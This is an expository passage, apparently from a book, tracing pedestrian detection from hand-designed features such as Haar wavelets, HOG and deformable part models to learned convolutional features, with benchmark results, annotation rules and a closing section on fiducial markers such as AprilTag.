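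## How well did hand-designed features find pedestrians?

From about 1997 to 2014, most researchers who built pedestrian detectors worked at the second degree of hand-definition, combining hand-designed features with a trained decision rule. Their results are good evidence of what hand-designed features can do, but much weaker evidence about hand-written definitions, because nobody wrote the decision rule by hand.

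### The first trained detectors

In 1997 a group at MIT that included Michael Oren, Constantine Papageorgiou and Tomaso Poggio described image windows with Haar wavelets, which are differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. If the pixels in the left half of a small square add up to 900 and those in the right half to 400, the feature is 500, which suggests a vertical edge. The group computed these differences at many positions and passed them to a support vector machine. In its simplest form, a support vector machine is a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to leave a wide gap between the scores of the two classes.

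Dariu Gavrila, who worked for the carmaker Daimler, used outlines instead. His program laid stored outlines of pedestrians over the edges in an image and averaged the distances from each outline's points to the nearest edge. A low average meant a good match. For example, an outline with four points at distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2 pixels would have an average of 1. This comes fairly close to defining a pedestrian as anything with one of these outlines, although the outlines came from pictures of real pedestrians and a trained classifier checked the matches.

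In 2003 Paul Viola, Michael Jones and Daniel Snow applied rectangle differences to both single images and the changes between video frames. They used AdaBoost, a training method that adds one simple test at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier tests got wrong. People defined the family of possible features, and training picked the useful ones.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

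Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, then at Inria, introduced the best-known hand-designed feature in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). The method, usually called HOG, summarises the directions of the edges in each part of a window. For a window 64 pixels wide and 128 tall, it has four steps:

1. **Gradients.** At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the upper from the lower. The two differences give the strength and direction of the change in brightness.
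2. **Votes.** The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each pixel votes for its gradient's direction, and stronger gradients get larger votes. There are nine bins, each 20° wide, which together cover 180°.
3. **Normalisation.** The program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 and divides the numbers in each block by their overall size.
4. **Classification.** A linear support vector machine multiplies all the resulting numbers by weights and adds them up.

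Suppose a pixel lies on the slanting edge of a dark coat. Its left and right neighbours have brightness 168 and 48, and the pixels above and below have 110 and 60. The differences are −120 and −50, so the strength is √(120² + 50²) = 130 and the direction is 22.6°. This is between the centres of the first two bins, at 10° and 30°, so the program splits the vote, giving 82 to the closer 30° bin and 48 to the 10° bin.

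Now suppose that ten of the cell's 64 pixels have this gradient, twelve lie on the coat's horizontal hem with strength 80 and direction 90°, and the rest are in uniform areas. If we ignore the votes that pixels share with neighbouring cells, the cell's histogram is:

| Bin centre | 10° | 30° | 50° | 70° | 90° | 110° | 130° | 150° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total vote | 480 | 820 | 0 | 0 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

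A block has four such histograms, or 36 numbers. To normalise them, the program divides each number by the square root of the sum of all their squares. If this root is 4,000, the three votes become 0.12, 0.205 and 0.24. The program then lowers any value above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales the block, so that a few very strong edges can't dominate it.

These steps remove some of the variation that made raw pixels hard to use. Halving the light halves every vote and the root, so the normalised values stay the same. A pale coat in front of a dark wall reverses each gradient, but opposite directions share a bin, so the histogram doesn't change. Moving the person by one pixel alters only some of the votes.

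The window has 8 × 16 cells, and a block of 2 × 2 cells fits into it in 7 × 15 = 105 positions. Each block provides 36 numbers, so the classifier receives 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers. Training sets a weight for each of these numbers and one constant.

In the notation of Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, a support vector machine chooses the weights β that minimise

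½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Here f(xᵢ) is the score of example i, and yᵢ is 1 for a pedestrian and −1 for background. A pedestrian with a score of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.7, and one with a score of 1.5 adds nothing. The first term favours small weights, and C sets the balance between that term and the penalties.

The formulas for HOG contain no description of a head or a leg. After training, the most influential blocks lay mainly around the outline of the head, shoulders and feet, though Dalal and Triggs had not programmed the detector to favor those areas. The same features can also describe a bicycle or a sofa, with different weights.

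### Choosing the formula by trial

Dalal and Triggs settled the details of HOG by changing one at a time and counting errors. They compared versions at one false positive per 10,000 background windows. Blurring the image slightly before computing the gradients reduced the share of pedestrians found from 89% to 80%, even though blurring removes noise and programs of the 1960s often began with it. Leaving out the normalisation made performance 27% worse. Accuracy improved as they added direction bins, up to about nine. A more complex classifier gained only about 3% and was much slower.

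They also tried separating dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones, but this made the detector worse at finding people, probably because clothes and backgrounds come in all shades. Felzenszwalb and colleagues later found that the distinction helps with some classes of object but not others.

HOG detected pedestrians much more accurately than earlier features did. It separated people from background almost perfectly on MIT's collection of pedestrian images, so Dalal and Triggs assembled a harder dataset, now called INRIA, with more than 1,800 images of people in varied poses and settings. On INRIA, HOG produced less than a tenth as many false positives as the best wavelet detector while missing a similar share of people.

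The formula was also partly redundant. Felzenszwalb and colleagues analysed a large number of HOG's 36-number descriptions and found that 11 combinations of the numbers held nearly all the information. Detectors worked equally well with a simpler set of 13 numbers, nine for direction and four for overall edge strength. HOG's designers had reasons for each step, but they needed labelled images to find out that nine bins would be enough and that blurring would hurt.

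### Adding movable parts

A HOG detector has a single rigid template, which suits people who stand or walk upright. When someone bends down or raises an arm, edges move into cells where they don't match the template. Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan (2008) proposed the deformable part model to deal with this, and extended it in a 2010 paper with Girshick.

The model has a root filter, which is a coarse template for the whole object, and several part filters, which cover smaller areas at twice the resolution. A filter is an array of weights for HOG-like features. For a root at position p₀ and parts at p₁ to pₙ, the score is

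score = F₀·φ(p₀) + Σ [Fᵢ·φ(pᵢ) − dᵢ·(Δxᵢ, Δyᵢ, Δxᵢ², Δyᵢ²)] + b.

The first term measures how well the root filter F₀ matches the features φ(p₀) at its position. The sum adds each part's match and subtracts a penalty for moving the part by Δxᵢ and Δyᵢ from its usual place. The weights dᵢ determine how heavily these moves are penalized, and b is a constant.

Suppose the program subtracts a penalty of 0.1 × (Δx² + Δy²) for moving a part, which is the setting at the start of training. A filter that responds to heads scores 0.8 at its usual place and 1.5 two steps to the right and one step up. The penalty for that move is 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5, which leaves 1.0. This is more than 0.8, so the program accepts the move. Moving five steps to the right would carry a penalty of 2.5 and would need a much better match.

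The program can find the best place for each part separately, because the penalty for each part depends only on its position relative to the root. With six parts and 1,000 possible places each, this takes about 6,000 checks instead of the 10^18 needed to check every arrangement. With a further shortcut, the program can reuse much of this work for different root positions.

The training images have boxes around whole people, with no labels for heads or limbs. The program therefore has to work out where the parts are while it learns what they look like. It alternates between two steps:

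1. It keeps the weights fixed and finds the highest-scoring arrangement of root and parts for each labelled person. The root must overlap the labelled box by at least half.
2. It treats these arrangements as correct and retrains all the weights, including the costs of moving the parts.

In the second step, the program still looks for the highest-scoring arrangement in each background window, since any arrangement that scores well there would be a false positive. There are too many background windows to use them all, so training concentrates on those that are difficult for the current model to classify.

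Neither step can make the training objective worse, but the procedure may settle on a poor solution if it starts badly. So Felzenszwalb and colleagues first train a root filter alone, then place six parts over the areas where its positive weights are strongest. Some parts end up on recognisable places such as the head or a shoulder, although nobody defined those parts by hand. In ACRONYM, by contrast, a user had to describe each fuselage and wing.

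### Results on ordinary photographs

The researchers tested their models on PASCAL, an annual competition that used photographs of everyday scenes. The 2008 version doubled the average precision of the best entry in the 2006 competition for detecting people. Felzenszwalb and colleagues also compared models with and without parts on the 2006 images:

| Model | People | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| One root filter | 24% | 48% |
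| Two root filters | 24% | 58% |
| One root filter with parts | 38% | 55% |
| Two root filters, each with parts | 37% | 62% |

Parts helped a lot in detecting people, whose limbs move. A second root filter did not help with people, but it did help with cars, which look very different from the side and from the front.

On the 2008 images, the full system had the best score in 9 of 20 classes and the second best in 8. On the 2007 images, its average precision was 57% for bicycles and 52% for cars, but only 37% for people, 9% for dogs and under 3% for birds. The system used the same feature formula for every class, so the formula suited some classes far better than others.

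Some of the errors were due to the scoring rules. For cats, the 20 most confident false positives were all the faces of real cats. The detector had drawn boxes around the faces alone, which didn't overlap enough with the boxes around the whole animals to count as correct.

### The Caltech benchmark

*Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Caltech dataset, which consists of video from a moving vehicle and looks quite unlike PASCAL's photographs. It was about 100 times larger than earlier collections. It has about 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 different pedestrians, according to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). Researchers usually test detectors on 4,024 of the dataset's images.

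Dollár and colleagues also showed that the usual way of counting errors was misleading. Dalal and Triggs, like others at the time, had tested their classifier on separate windows. Such a test may leave out windows that contain half a torso or a person at the wrong scale, but a detector has to classify many of these in a full image. One variant of HOG with a more complex classifier scored better on separate windows but lost its advantage on whole images. Researchers then switched to counting false positives per image.

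The group's follow-up, also called *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), tested sixteen detectors on six datasets. It describes the results as disappointing for pedestrians who were partly hidden or only a few pixels tall. The headline miss rates for Caltech usually cover only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, so they leave out many of these cases.

*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors on the Caltech dataset. The table gives log-average miss rates for some of them.

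| Detector | Main change | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Viola and Jones, 2003 | Brightness differences between rectangles | 95% |
| HOG, 2005 | Edge directions | 68% |
| Deformable part model, 2010 | Movable parts | 63% |
| ChnFtrs, 2009 | Edge directions and colour, with decision trees | 56% |
| SquaresChnFtrs, 2013 | Search over the sizes of image areas | 50% |
| The same, trained on Caltech | More suitable training images | 35% |
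| Katamari, 2014 | More features, motion and neighbouring people | 22% |

This is rapid progress, but the best detector still missed more than one in five of the easier pedestrians. A detector's miss rate also depends heavily on the test images. SquaresChnFtrs, trained on the INRIA dataset, missed 17% of pedestrians on INRIA's test images and 50% on Caltech's.

### What drove the progress?

Omran and colleagues concluded that better features explained most of the improvement. Published detectors differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't establish this. The researchers instead tested it by keeping the same general type of classifier and changing mainly the features. They began with brightness alone, as Viola and Jones had, then added edge directions and finally colour. These changes reproduced much of the historical improvement.

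The main detector, SquaresChnFtrs, computes ten values at each pixel. Six record edge strength in different directions, one records overall edge strength and three record colour. The classifier consists of 2,048 small decision trees, each with three comparisons, such as whether the total edge strength in a particular square is above 40. Training chooses the squares and thresholds for all 6,144 comparisons. People wrote the formulas for the ten values but would be unlikely to write that many thresholds by hand.

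There is good evidence that features mattered, but training images mattered a great deal too. Going from Viola and Jones's features to SquaresChnFtrs reduced the miss rate by 45 points. Training SquaresChnFtrs on Caltech images instead of INRIA images, without changing the formulas, reduced it by another 15 points, more than all the final additions achieved together. Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of training data dominates the differences between the detectors they compared.

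The final additions brought smaller gains. Starting from an error rate of 35%, extra features computed from the ten basic values lowered it by 3.5 points, motion between video frames by 4.5, and a second detector for pairs of people by 5.4. All three together lowered it by 12.3 points, only slightly less than the sum of 13.4, so they seem to have corrected mostly different errors.

More specific knowledge about pedestrians did not clearly help. The InformedHaar detector used rectangle features tailored to the shape of pedestrians and had a miss rate of 34.6%. SquaresChnFtrs reached 34.8% without such tailoring, by trying squares of every size. Rigid templates also often beat deformable part models on Caltech, although parts gave a large gain on PASCAL. Parts probably helped less on Caltech because people in a street are mostly upright, while people in holiday and sports photographs take up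 many more poses.

Training on a larger dataset was not always better either. On street scenes from a third dataset, ETH, SquaresChnFtrs missed 56% of pedestrians after training on INRIA and 76% after training on the larger Caltech dataset. Omran and colleagues suggest that a few varied pedestrians are more useful than many similar ones. Caltech has about 150 boxes per person because the same people appear in frame after frame.

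In 2014 there was still little sign that learned features would beat hand-designed ones. One network that learned its features directly from pixels did reasonably well on INRIA but poorly on Caltech. Other networks roughly matched the best part models, but most of them started from hand-designed edge and colour features. Omran and colleagues saw no clear evidence that deep networks trained only on pedestrian images were good at learning features for detection. They added that nobody had yet reported results with features learned beforehand from a much larger and more general collection of photographs. Networks overtook the hand-designed detectors soon afterwards.

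### Replacing parts of the detector with people

A detector can fail because its features leave out something important, or because a later step uses them badly. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) tried to separate these causes by having people perform individual steps of a part-based detector.

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and used 50 images from INRIA and 100 from PASCAL. To replace the part detector, they cut the images into small overlapping patches, shuffled them, and asked ten people whether each patch showed a head, a torso, an arm, some other part or no person at all. A program then combined the answers in the usual way.

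To have workers replace the step that judges how the parts are arranged, the researchers hid the photograph and showed only coloured patches where parts had been found, such as red for a head and blue for a torso. The workers then said whether a person was there. In a third task, workers drew boxes around people in whole images, which let them use the surroundings and decide which overlapping detections belonged to the same person.

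When people detected the parts, average precision rose by up to 24 points on PASCAL, where the program alone scored 46%. Letting people use the whole image and merge the detections themselves gained up to 15 points. But people were no better than the program at judging how the parts fitted together. A simple formula for the relations between an object's parts was good enough, although earlier researchers had put much effort into describing them. The main difficulty was finding the parts, as it had been in the geometric systems of the 1980s.

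Parikh and Zitnick also tested workers on images with some of the information removed. Removing colour or reducing the resolution made little difference. Showing only the strength of local changes in brightness, normalised much as in HOG, made workers significantly worse at recognising windows and parts, especially on PASCAL. This suggests that such features discard information that people use. Workers did much better when they saw a whole image in this form, so the surroundings can make up for some of the loss.

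The experiment has limits. The workers looked for parts with names, while a trained detector can use any patch that helps. The workers may also have been careless, so Parikh and Zitnick treat the gains as lower bounds. The gradient pictures also differed from HOG features because they kept the position of every pixel and did not sort the gradients into direction bins.

### Looking through "HOG glasses"

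Carl Vondrick and colleagues tested what information HOG loses by turning its features back into images. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), they describe this as the first inversion of HOG. Their best method learns a set of image building blocks and a matching set of HOG blocks from many examples. It inverts a set of features in less than a second by finding a combination of HOG blocks that reproduces them and then combining the matching image blocks in the same proportions.

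The result is a blurry grey picture consistent with the features. It can't fully reproduce the original, because many different images have nearly the same HOG features. But it lets people see which differences between images the detector can still use.

Vondrick and colleagues used these pictures to study false positives. Many of a detector's confident mistakes were obvious in the original photographs, but in the reconstructions the same windows looked very much like the object the detector had reported. These mistakes, like the non-existent car in Tomasi's notes, come from the features, not the training.

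*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) also tested how well people could classify image windows from the HOG reconstructions alone. People did about as well as a deformable part model on cars, somewhat better on chairs and clearly better on cats. They were slightly worse than the model at recognizing people, perhaps because we easily imagine human figures in vague shapes. When they saw the original photographs of chairs, they were almost always right. The trained classifier was therefore already getting most of what a person could get from HOG for cars and chairs, but had more room to improve on cats.

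A reconstruction may add errors, so people's scores may underestimate what HOG contains. Still, the results fit another finding by Omran and colleagues, that none of the detectors they tested this way was perfect even on its own training images. Differences between new and old images therefore could not explain all the errors. Omran and colleagues concluded that detectors needed either better features or more complex classifiers.

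A hand-written decision rule based on HOG would have the same blind spots, and its author would also have to choose the 3,781 numbers that training chose. It might make more errors than the trained version or, conceivably, fewer. The Caltech results don't show which, because every detector that Omran and colleagues compared had a trained decision rule.

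## What changed when features were learned?

Around 2012, researchers began using training to set the formulas for the features as well as the weights of the final decision. They usually used a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small arrays of weights, called filters, over its input and adds up the weighted values at every position.

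The row of pixels across the dark coat is 184 176 168 60 48 56 172 180. The filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 60 − 176 = −116 at the third pixel and 180 − 56 = 124 at the seventh. HOG starts from the same differences, using three numbers that Dalal and Triggs chose by hand. In a convolutional network, training sets these numbers, and later layers apply further filters to the results. Many networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

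### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), its annual contest gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if none was correct.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers that worked directly from the colour values of the pixels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists its official error rate as 16.4%. The best entry with hand-designed features, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next two had 27.0% and 27.1%. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version of AlexNet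 that also trained on extra images.

The entries with hand-designed features also trained classifiers on the same photographs, so more labels don't explain the gap. But AlexNet also used a lot of computing on graphics processors, and the contest didn't test how well the Tokyo features could have done with an equally large classifier.

Most teams switched to convolutional networks the following year. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, which includes telling dog breeds apart.

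### From photographs to objects

Researchers at the 2012 contest workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to finding objects within a scene. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, tested this with a detector called R-CNN. It works in four steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object of any kind.
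2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A network like AlexNet turns each region into 4,096 learned features.
4. A linear support vector machine for each class scores the features.

The table gives average precision on the PASCAL images of 2010, both for people and as a mean over all 20 classes.

| Detector | All classes | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.4% | 47.7% |
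| Hand-designed features on the same proposed regions | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| R-CNN with a final adjustment of the boxes | 53.7% | 58.1% |

The detector in the second row used the same proposed regions as R-CNN but with hand-designed features, so the regions don't explain R-CNN's better results. R-CNN's gain over the part model was much smaller for people than for most classes. For cats, average precision rose from 27% with the part model to 70% with R-CNN and the box adjustment.

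### Features, data and computing

A cleaner test of the features is to replace them and keep the rest of the detector. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) did this in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* by training a part model on features from an AlexNet-style network instead of HOG. On the 2007 PASCAL images, the mean over all classes rose from 33.7% to 45.2%, and the figure for people rose from 43.2% to 53.7%.

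The new detector's training procedure also added badly placed boxes around real objects as negative examples. Without these, the detector scored 38.8%, so the learned features alone may account for less than half of the gain. Those features also came from a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. HOG could not have benefited from the photographs in the same way, because its formula is fixed.

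In the R-CNN experiments, retraining the features on new examples improved accuracy even after adding examples for the final classifiers alone had stopped helping. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, adding up to 500 examples per class for the final classifiers raised the mean average precision from 20.9% to 24.1%, and adding up to 1,000 made essentially no further difference. Retraining the network's features as well raised the score to 26.5% with the original small set of examples and to 29.7% with the extra 1,000 per class.

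More computing also improved accuracy. When Girshick and colleagues switched to a deeper network that took about seven times as long to run, R-CNN's score on the 2007 images rose from 58.5% to 66.0%. However, the number of weights did not predict accuracy well. Before retraining on PASCAL, features that used 6% of the original network's weights scored 44.2%, compared with 44.7% for features from its last layer.

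We can't add these gains together to work out how much of the progress came from features, data or computing, because each depended on the others. A large network needs many examples and a fast computer to learn useful features.

### A part model is also a network

Deformable part models and convolutional networks look like rival designs, but Girshick and colleagues showed that any deformable part model can be rewritten as a convolutional network that gives the same scores. The rewriting goes through the part model's calculation in order:

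1. Comparing the root and part filters with the features at every position is already a convolution.
2. Letting each part move, at a cost, is a general form of max pooling.
3. Adding each part's score at the right distance from the root is another convolution, whose filter has a single 1 for each part and zeros elsewhere.
4. Choosing between templates, such as front and side views of a car, means taking the largest of several scores.

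The least obvious of these steps is the one about moving parts. For a part with match score f(q) at position q, the part model calculates

D(p) = max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)],

where p is the part's usual place and d is the penalty for moving. In the earlier example, a head filter scored 0.8 at its usual place and 1.5 at a place whose penalty was 0.5, so D(p) = 1.0. Ordinary max pooling sets d to zero within a fixed neighbourhood and to infinity outside it. If the better place lies inside the neighbourhood, the result is 1.5, and if it lies outside, the result is 0.8.

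The construction works only if a program can find the best arrangement of parts exactly, in a fixed number of steps. It also takes a grid of features as given. But it shows that the two designs differ more in how much of the formula people fix in advance than in the kind of formula. For example, training could set the zeros and ones in the third step.

Learned features also made explicit parts less useful. With HOG, adding parts raised the mean score from 25.2% to 33.7%, but with learned features, adding eight parts to each template raised it only from 43.3% to 44.4%. The best version had no explicit parts. One of its learned features responded to human faces and another to cat heads, so the features seem to have detected much of what explicit parts were meant to detect.

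### Pedestrian detection after 2014

Pedestrian detectors changed more gradually. In 2015 the best published detector on the Caltech benchmark was still Checkerboards, which applied 61 filters to hand-designed edge and colour features and used trained decision trees. It had a log-average miss rate of 18.5%.

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Shanshan Zhang and her colleagues compared pedestrian detectors with people. They asked experts to mark pedestrians in the Caltech test images, shown one at a time in random order so that the experts couldn't use motion. The experts marked about a tenth of the images twice, and their results differed in only one box. When the best detectors were set to find about 95% of pedestrians, as the experts did, they made ten times as many errors as the experts.

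Adding a network alone didn't close this gap. Zhang and colleagues used AlexNet to rescore the boxes proposed by other detectors. This reduced the miss rate of a weak hand-designed detector from 48.0% to 28.5% but raised the miss rate of the Checkerboards detector from 16.1% to 21.0%. AlexNet was good at rejecting background but gave high scores to badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, which count as false positives. A deeper network combined with a step that adjusted the boxes lowered the Checkerboards miss rate to 11.1%.

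For a while, the best detectors mixed learned and hand-designed features. *Pushing the Limits of Deep CNNs for Pedestrian Detection* (2016) reports a miss rate of 10.7% with learned features and a record low after adding two hand-designed ones, including motion between frames. A few months later, the detector in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reached 9.6% without any hand-designed features. Its designers concluded that such features were not essential on Caltech.

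Both the detectors and the labels improved. Zhang's group corrected the Caltech labels, in which some boxes were missing, misplaced or drawn around things that weren't people. The table gives miss rates on the original and corrected test labels.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboards, 2015 | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Faster R-CNN variant, 2016 | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| PedHunter, 2019 | – | 2.3% |

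Part of this progress came from training on better labels. A simplified relative of Checkerboards cut its miss rate on the corrected test labels from 17.2% to 13.0% after training on cleaner bounding boxes, with no change to its features. PedHunter's designers also relabelled their training images by hand.

### Current failures

By 2020, *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* described the Caltech benchmark as nearly saturated. But a detector that does well on Caltech can do much worse on other datasets. *PedHunter* (2019) reports that the same method had miss rates of 8.3% on CityPersons, another collection of street scenes, and 39.5% on CrowdHuman, which shows dense crowds.

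The headline figures still leave out small and heavily hidden pedestrians. They cover only the "reasonable" subset, which requires at least 65% of the body to be visible, as *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection* (2019) explains. On Caltech, the detector in *Too Far to See?* (2017) still had a miss rate of 41.9% for distant pedestrians, down from the previous best of 60.5%. On CityPersons, the 2022 detector F2DNet has a miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% for pedestrians who are less than 65% visible, according to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*.

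The reasonable subset can exclude even someone standing directly in front of the car. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* therefore proposes a separate test for nearby, clearly visible pedestrians, based on braking distance. At 30 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to brake on a slippery road and travels another 4 metres while the system reacts. Adding a margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car brings the total to 22 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in a CityPersons image, so the test covers pedestrians who appear at least that tall.

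*Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that detectors miss significantly more people when any joint is hidden, when the legs are together or when the person is seen from the side. People with their legs together are often waiting to cross, so these misses could be dangerous. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows examples in which a baseline detector merges neighbouring people in a crowd into one blob, or barely responds to someone partly hidden at the edge of the image. The paper's improved detector does better on these examples, but the detector's designers chose them.

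More general systems also make perceptual errors. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that small models that answer questions about images in words sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian less than 20 metres away. This may not apply to much larger models.

### Asking for a class by name

Some recent detectors accept the name of a class instead of using a fixed list of classes. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. The system still learns its concepts from examples. The phrase works only because the system has already trained on 4 million different phrases with 52 million outlined examples, which people and other trained models checked.

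SAM 3's main score multiplies how well it outlines objects by how well it judges whether any are present. On the benchmark's most carefully labelled images, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored 72.8. People fell short of 100 partly because they disagreed about what phrases meant. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. To allow for this, Carion and colleagues collected three sets of labels for each phrase and scored the system against the set that best matched its answer.

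Examples of what a phrase does not cover were very important in training. Adding 30 tempting but wrong phrases per image raised the score of a test version from 28.3 to 43.0. These phrases are similar to the near misses used to teach Winston's program what an arch is.

Pointing also remains useful after training. When Carion and colleagues had a simulated user correct SAM 3 by marking three examples in an image, the model scored 21.6 points higher than with the phrase alone. This fits Polanyi's observation that people use pointing to teach one another to recognise things.

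### What people still write

People still choose a network's architecture, the loss that training minimises and many smaller rules. For R-CNN, Girshick and colleagues had to decide when a region that covers part of a car should count as an example of "not a car". After trying several limits, they counted regions whose overlap with the car was less than 0.3. A limit of 0.5 lowered average precision by 5 points, and a limit of 0 lowered it by 4.

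The rules for annotators come closest to a definition of the class. In the corrected Caltech labels, annotators drew a line from the top of each person's head to the point between the feet, guessing the position of either end if it was hidden. They marked crowds, posters, statues and anything they couldn't decide about as "ignore regions", which don't affect a detector's score. Caltech has no separate class for cyclists, and Zhang and colleagues list them among the people Checkerboards missed.

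CityPersons, which Zhang and two colleagues published in 2017, draws finer distinctions. Its annotators label people who are walking, running or standing as pedestrians, and give riders, seated people and people in unusual postures separate labels. They mark mannequins, reflections, posters and groups too dense to separate as ignore regions. A cyclist can therefore count as a missed pedestrian on Caltech but not on CityPersons.

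These rules partly define "pedestrian" for people. They settle some borderline cases, such as the cyclist, and avoid others, such as the poster. But they leave words like "person", "head" and "feet" undefined. The Caltech annotators could also watch the whole video before deciding whether someone was there, so some labels depend on information missing from the single image a detector receives.

Changing the labels changes what a detector learns. Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of detector on the original and corrected Caltech boxes and tested each version on both:

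| Training labels | Miss rate on original labels | Miss rate on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Corrected | 31.7% | 25.7% |

Each version of the detector did better on the kind of labels it had trained on, even though all the labels described the same street scenes. The sets of labels differed mostly because of mistakes and box positions, rather than disagreements about who is a pedestrian, but the detector still learned those differences.

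### Is convolution hand-built knowledge?

Convolutional networks are arguably not learned from scratch, because people used what they understood about images to design them. They used the same filter at every position on the assumption that a pedestrian looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right, and max pooling on the assumption that small shifts rarely matter.

Learned features still contain some hand-built knowledge, in the form of assumptions built into the network. But these assumptions are not specific to pedestrians, and AlexNet used the same ones for 1,000 categories. HOG is general too, but people fixed its whole formula, whereas training a network can change which image windows its features fail to distinguish.

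Newer designs build in less and leave more to training. SAM 3, for example, is a transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of an image can exchange information directly. Its designers still added a rule that helps it focus on the area around each object.

### What the networks respond to

A network can label images correctly without using the properties that people use. Girshick and colleagues looked for the image regions that most strongly activated individual features in R-CNN. Some features responded to people or text, but one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, and another to red blobs. The first layer had learned filters for edges and contrasting colours, much like those people had designed by hand.

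Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested the role of texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard network trained on ImageNet chose it 22% of the time. Training the same network on pictures with scrambled textures raised its figure to 81%, so the bias came largely from the training images and not from convolution. In 2023 a Google transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time.

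Networks are also sensitive to changes that people hardly notice. In an adversarial example, someone alters many pixels slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes exploit real patterns in the data. They altered small photographs this way and labelled each with the wrong class that the alteration suggested to the classifier. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

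The network must have learned patterns that help to tell cats from dogs but that people don't see. Training on correctly labelled altered images makes networks less sensitive to these patterns, but it has not removed the problem. In 2024, one of the most resistant classifiers for the same ten classes correctly identified only about 74% of images when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

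## Where do hand-written definitions work?

Engineers often simplify a machine's environment instead of making the machine flexible enough to cope with it. Autor calls this way around Polanyi's paradox "environmental control", according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2014). A railway is an old example, since a train on a track doesn't need steering.

Hand-written definitions can work in vision when people control what the program sees. They can write a definition that a program can compute, then build the object or arrange the scene to satisfy it, instead of fitting a definition to things that already exist. A coin-sorting machine can use a written rule because the Mint makes every coin to a stated size and mass. The MIT group's plain scenes for July 1966 were only a first step, but a factory can keep its scenes simple indefinitely.

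### Finding a printed square

A fiducial marker is a printed pattern designed so that a simple program can find and identify it. AprilTag, a system of such markers from the University of Michigan, is popular in robotics. A tag from its 36h11 family has a 6 by 6 grid of black or white cells inside a black square border with a white margin. Robots use tags to work out where they are. In one robotics competition, the organisers have placed tags at known positions around the playing field since 2023, according to WPILib's guide for teams, *What Are AprilTags?*

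The original detector, which Olson, in *AprilTag*, describes, has six steps:

1. **Edges.** The program blurs the image slightly and calculates the strength and direction of the change in brightness at each pixel.
2. **Lines.** It groups neighbouring pixels whose changes are similar and fits a straight line to each group, noting which side is darker.
3. **Quadrilaterals.** It looks for four lines that enclose a dark area. Each line has to start near the end of the previous one, where "near" means within twice the line's length plus five pixels.
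4. **Perspective.** From the four corners, it calculates where each cell of the grid should appear in the image.
5. **Reading.** It decides whether each cell is black or white, which gives 36 bits.
6. **Codeword.** It compares the bits with a list of valid codes and reports a tag if one of them is close enough.

People wrote all these rules, including the thresholds, so AprilTag belongs to the first degree of hand-definition. Its first step resembles HOG's, but blurring made HOG worse at finding pedestrians, while Olson recommends it for tags. The designer made the edges of a tag's border long enough to remain detectable after blurring.

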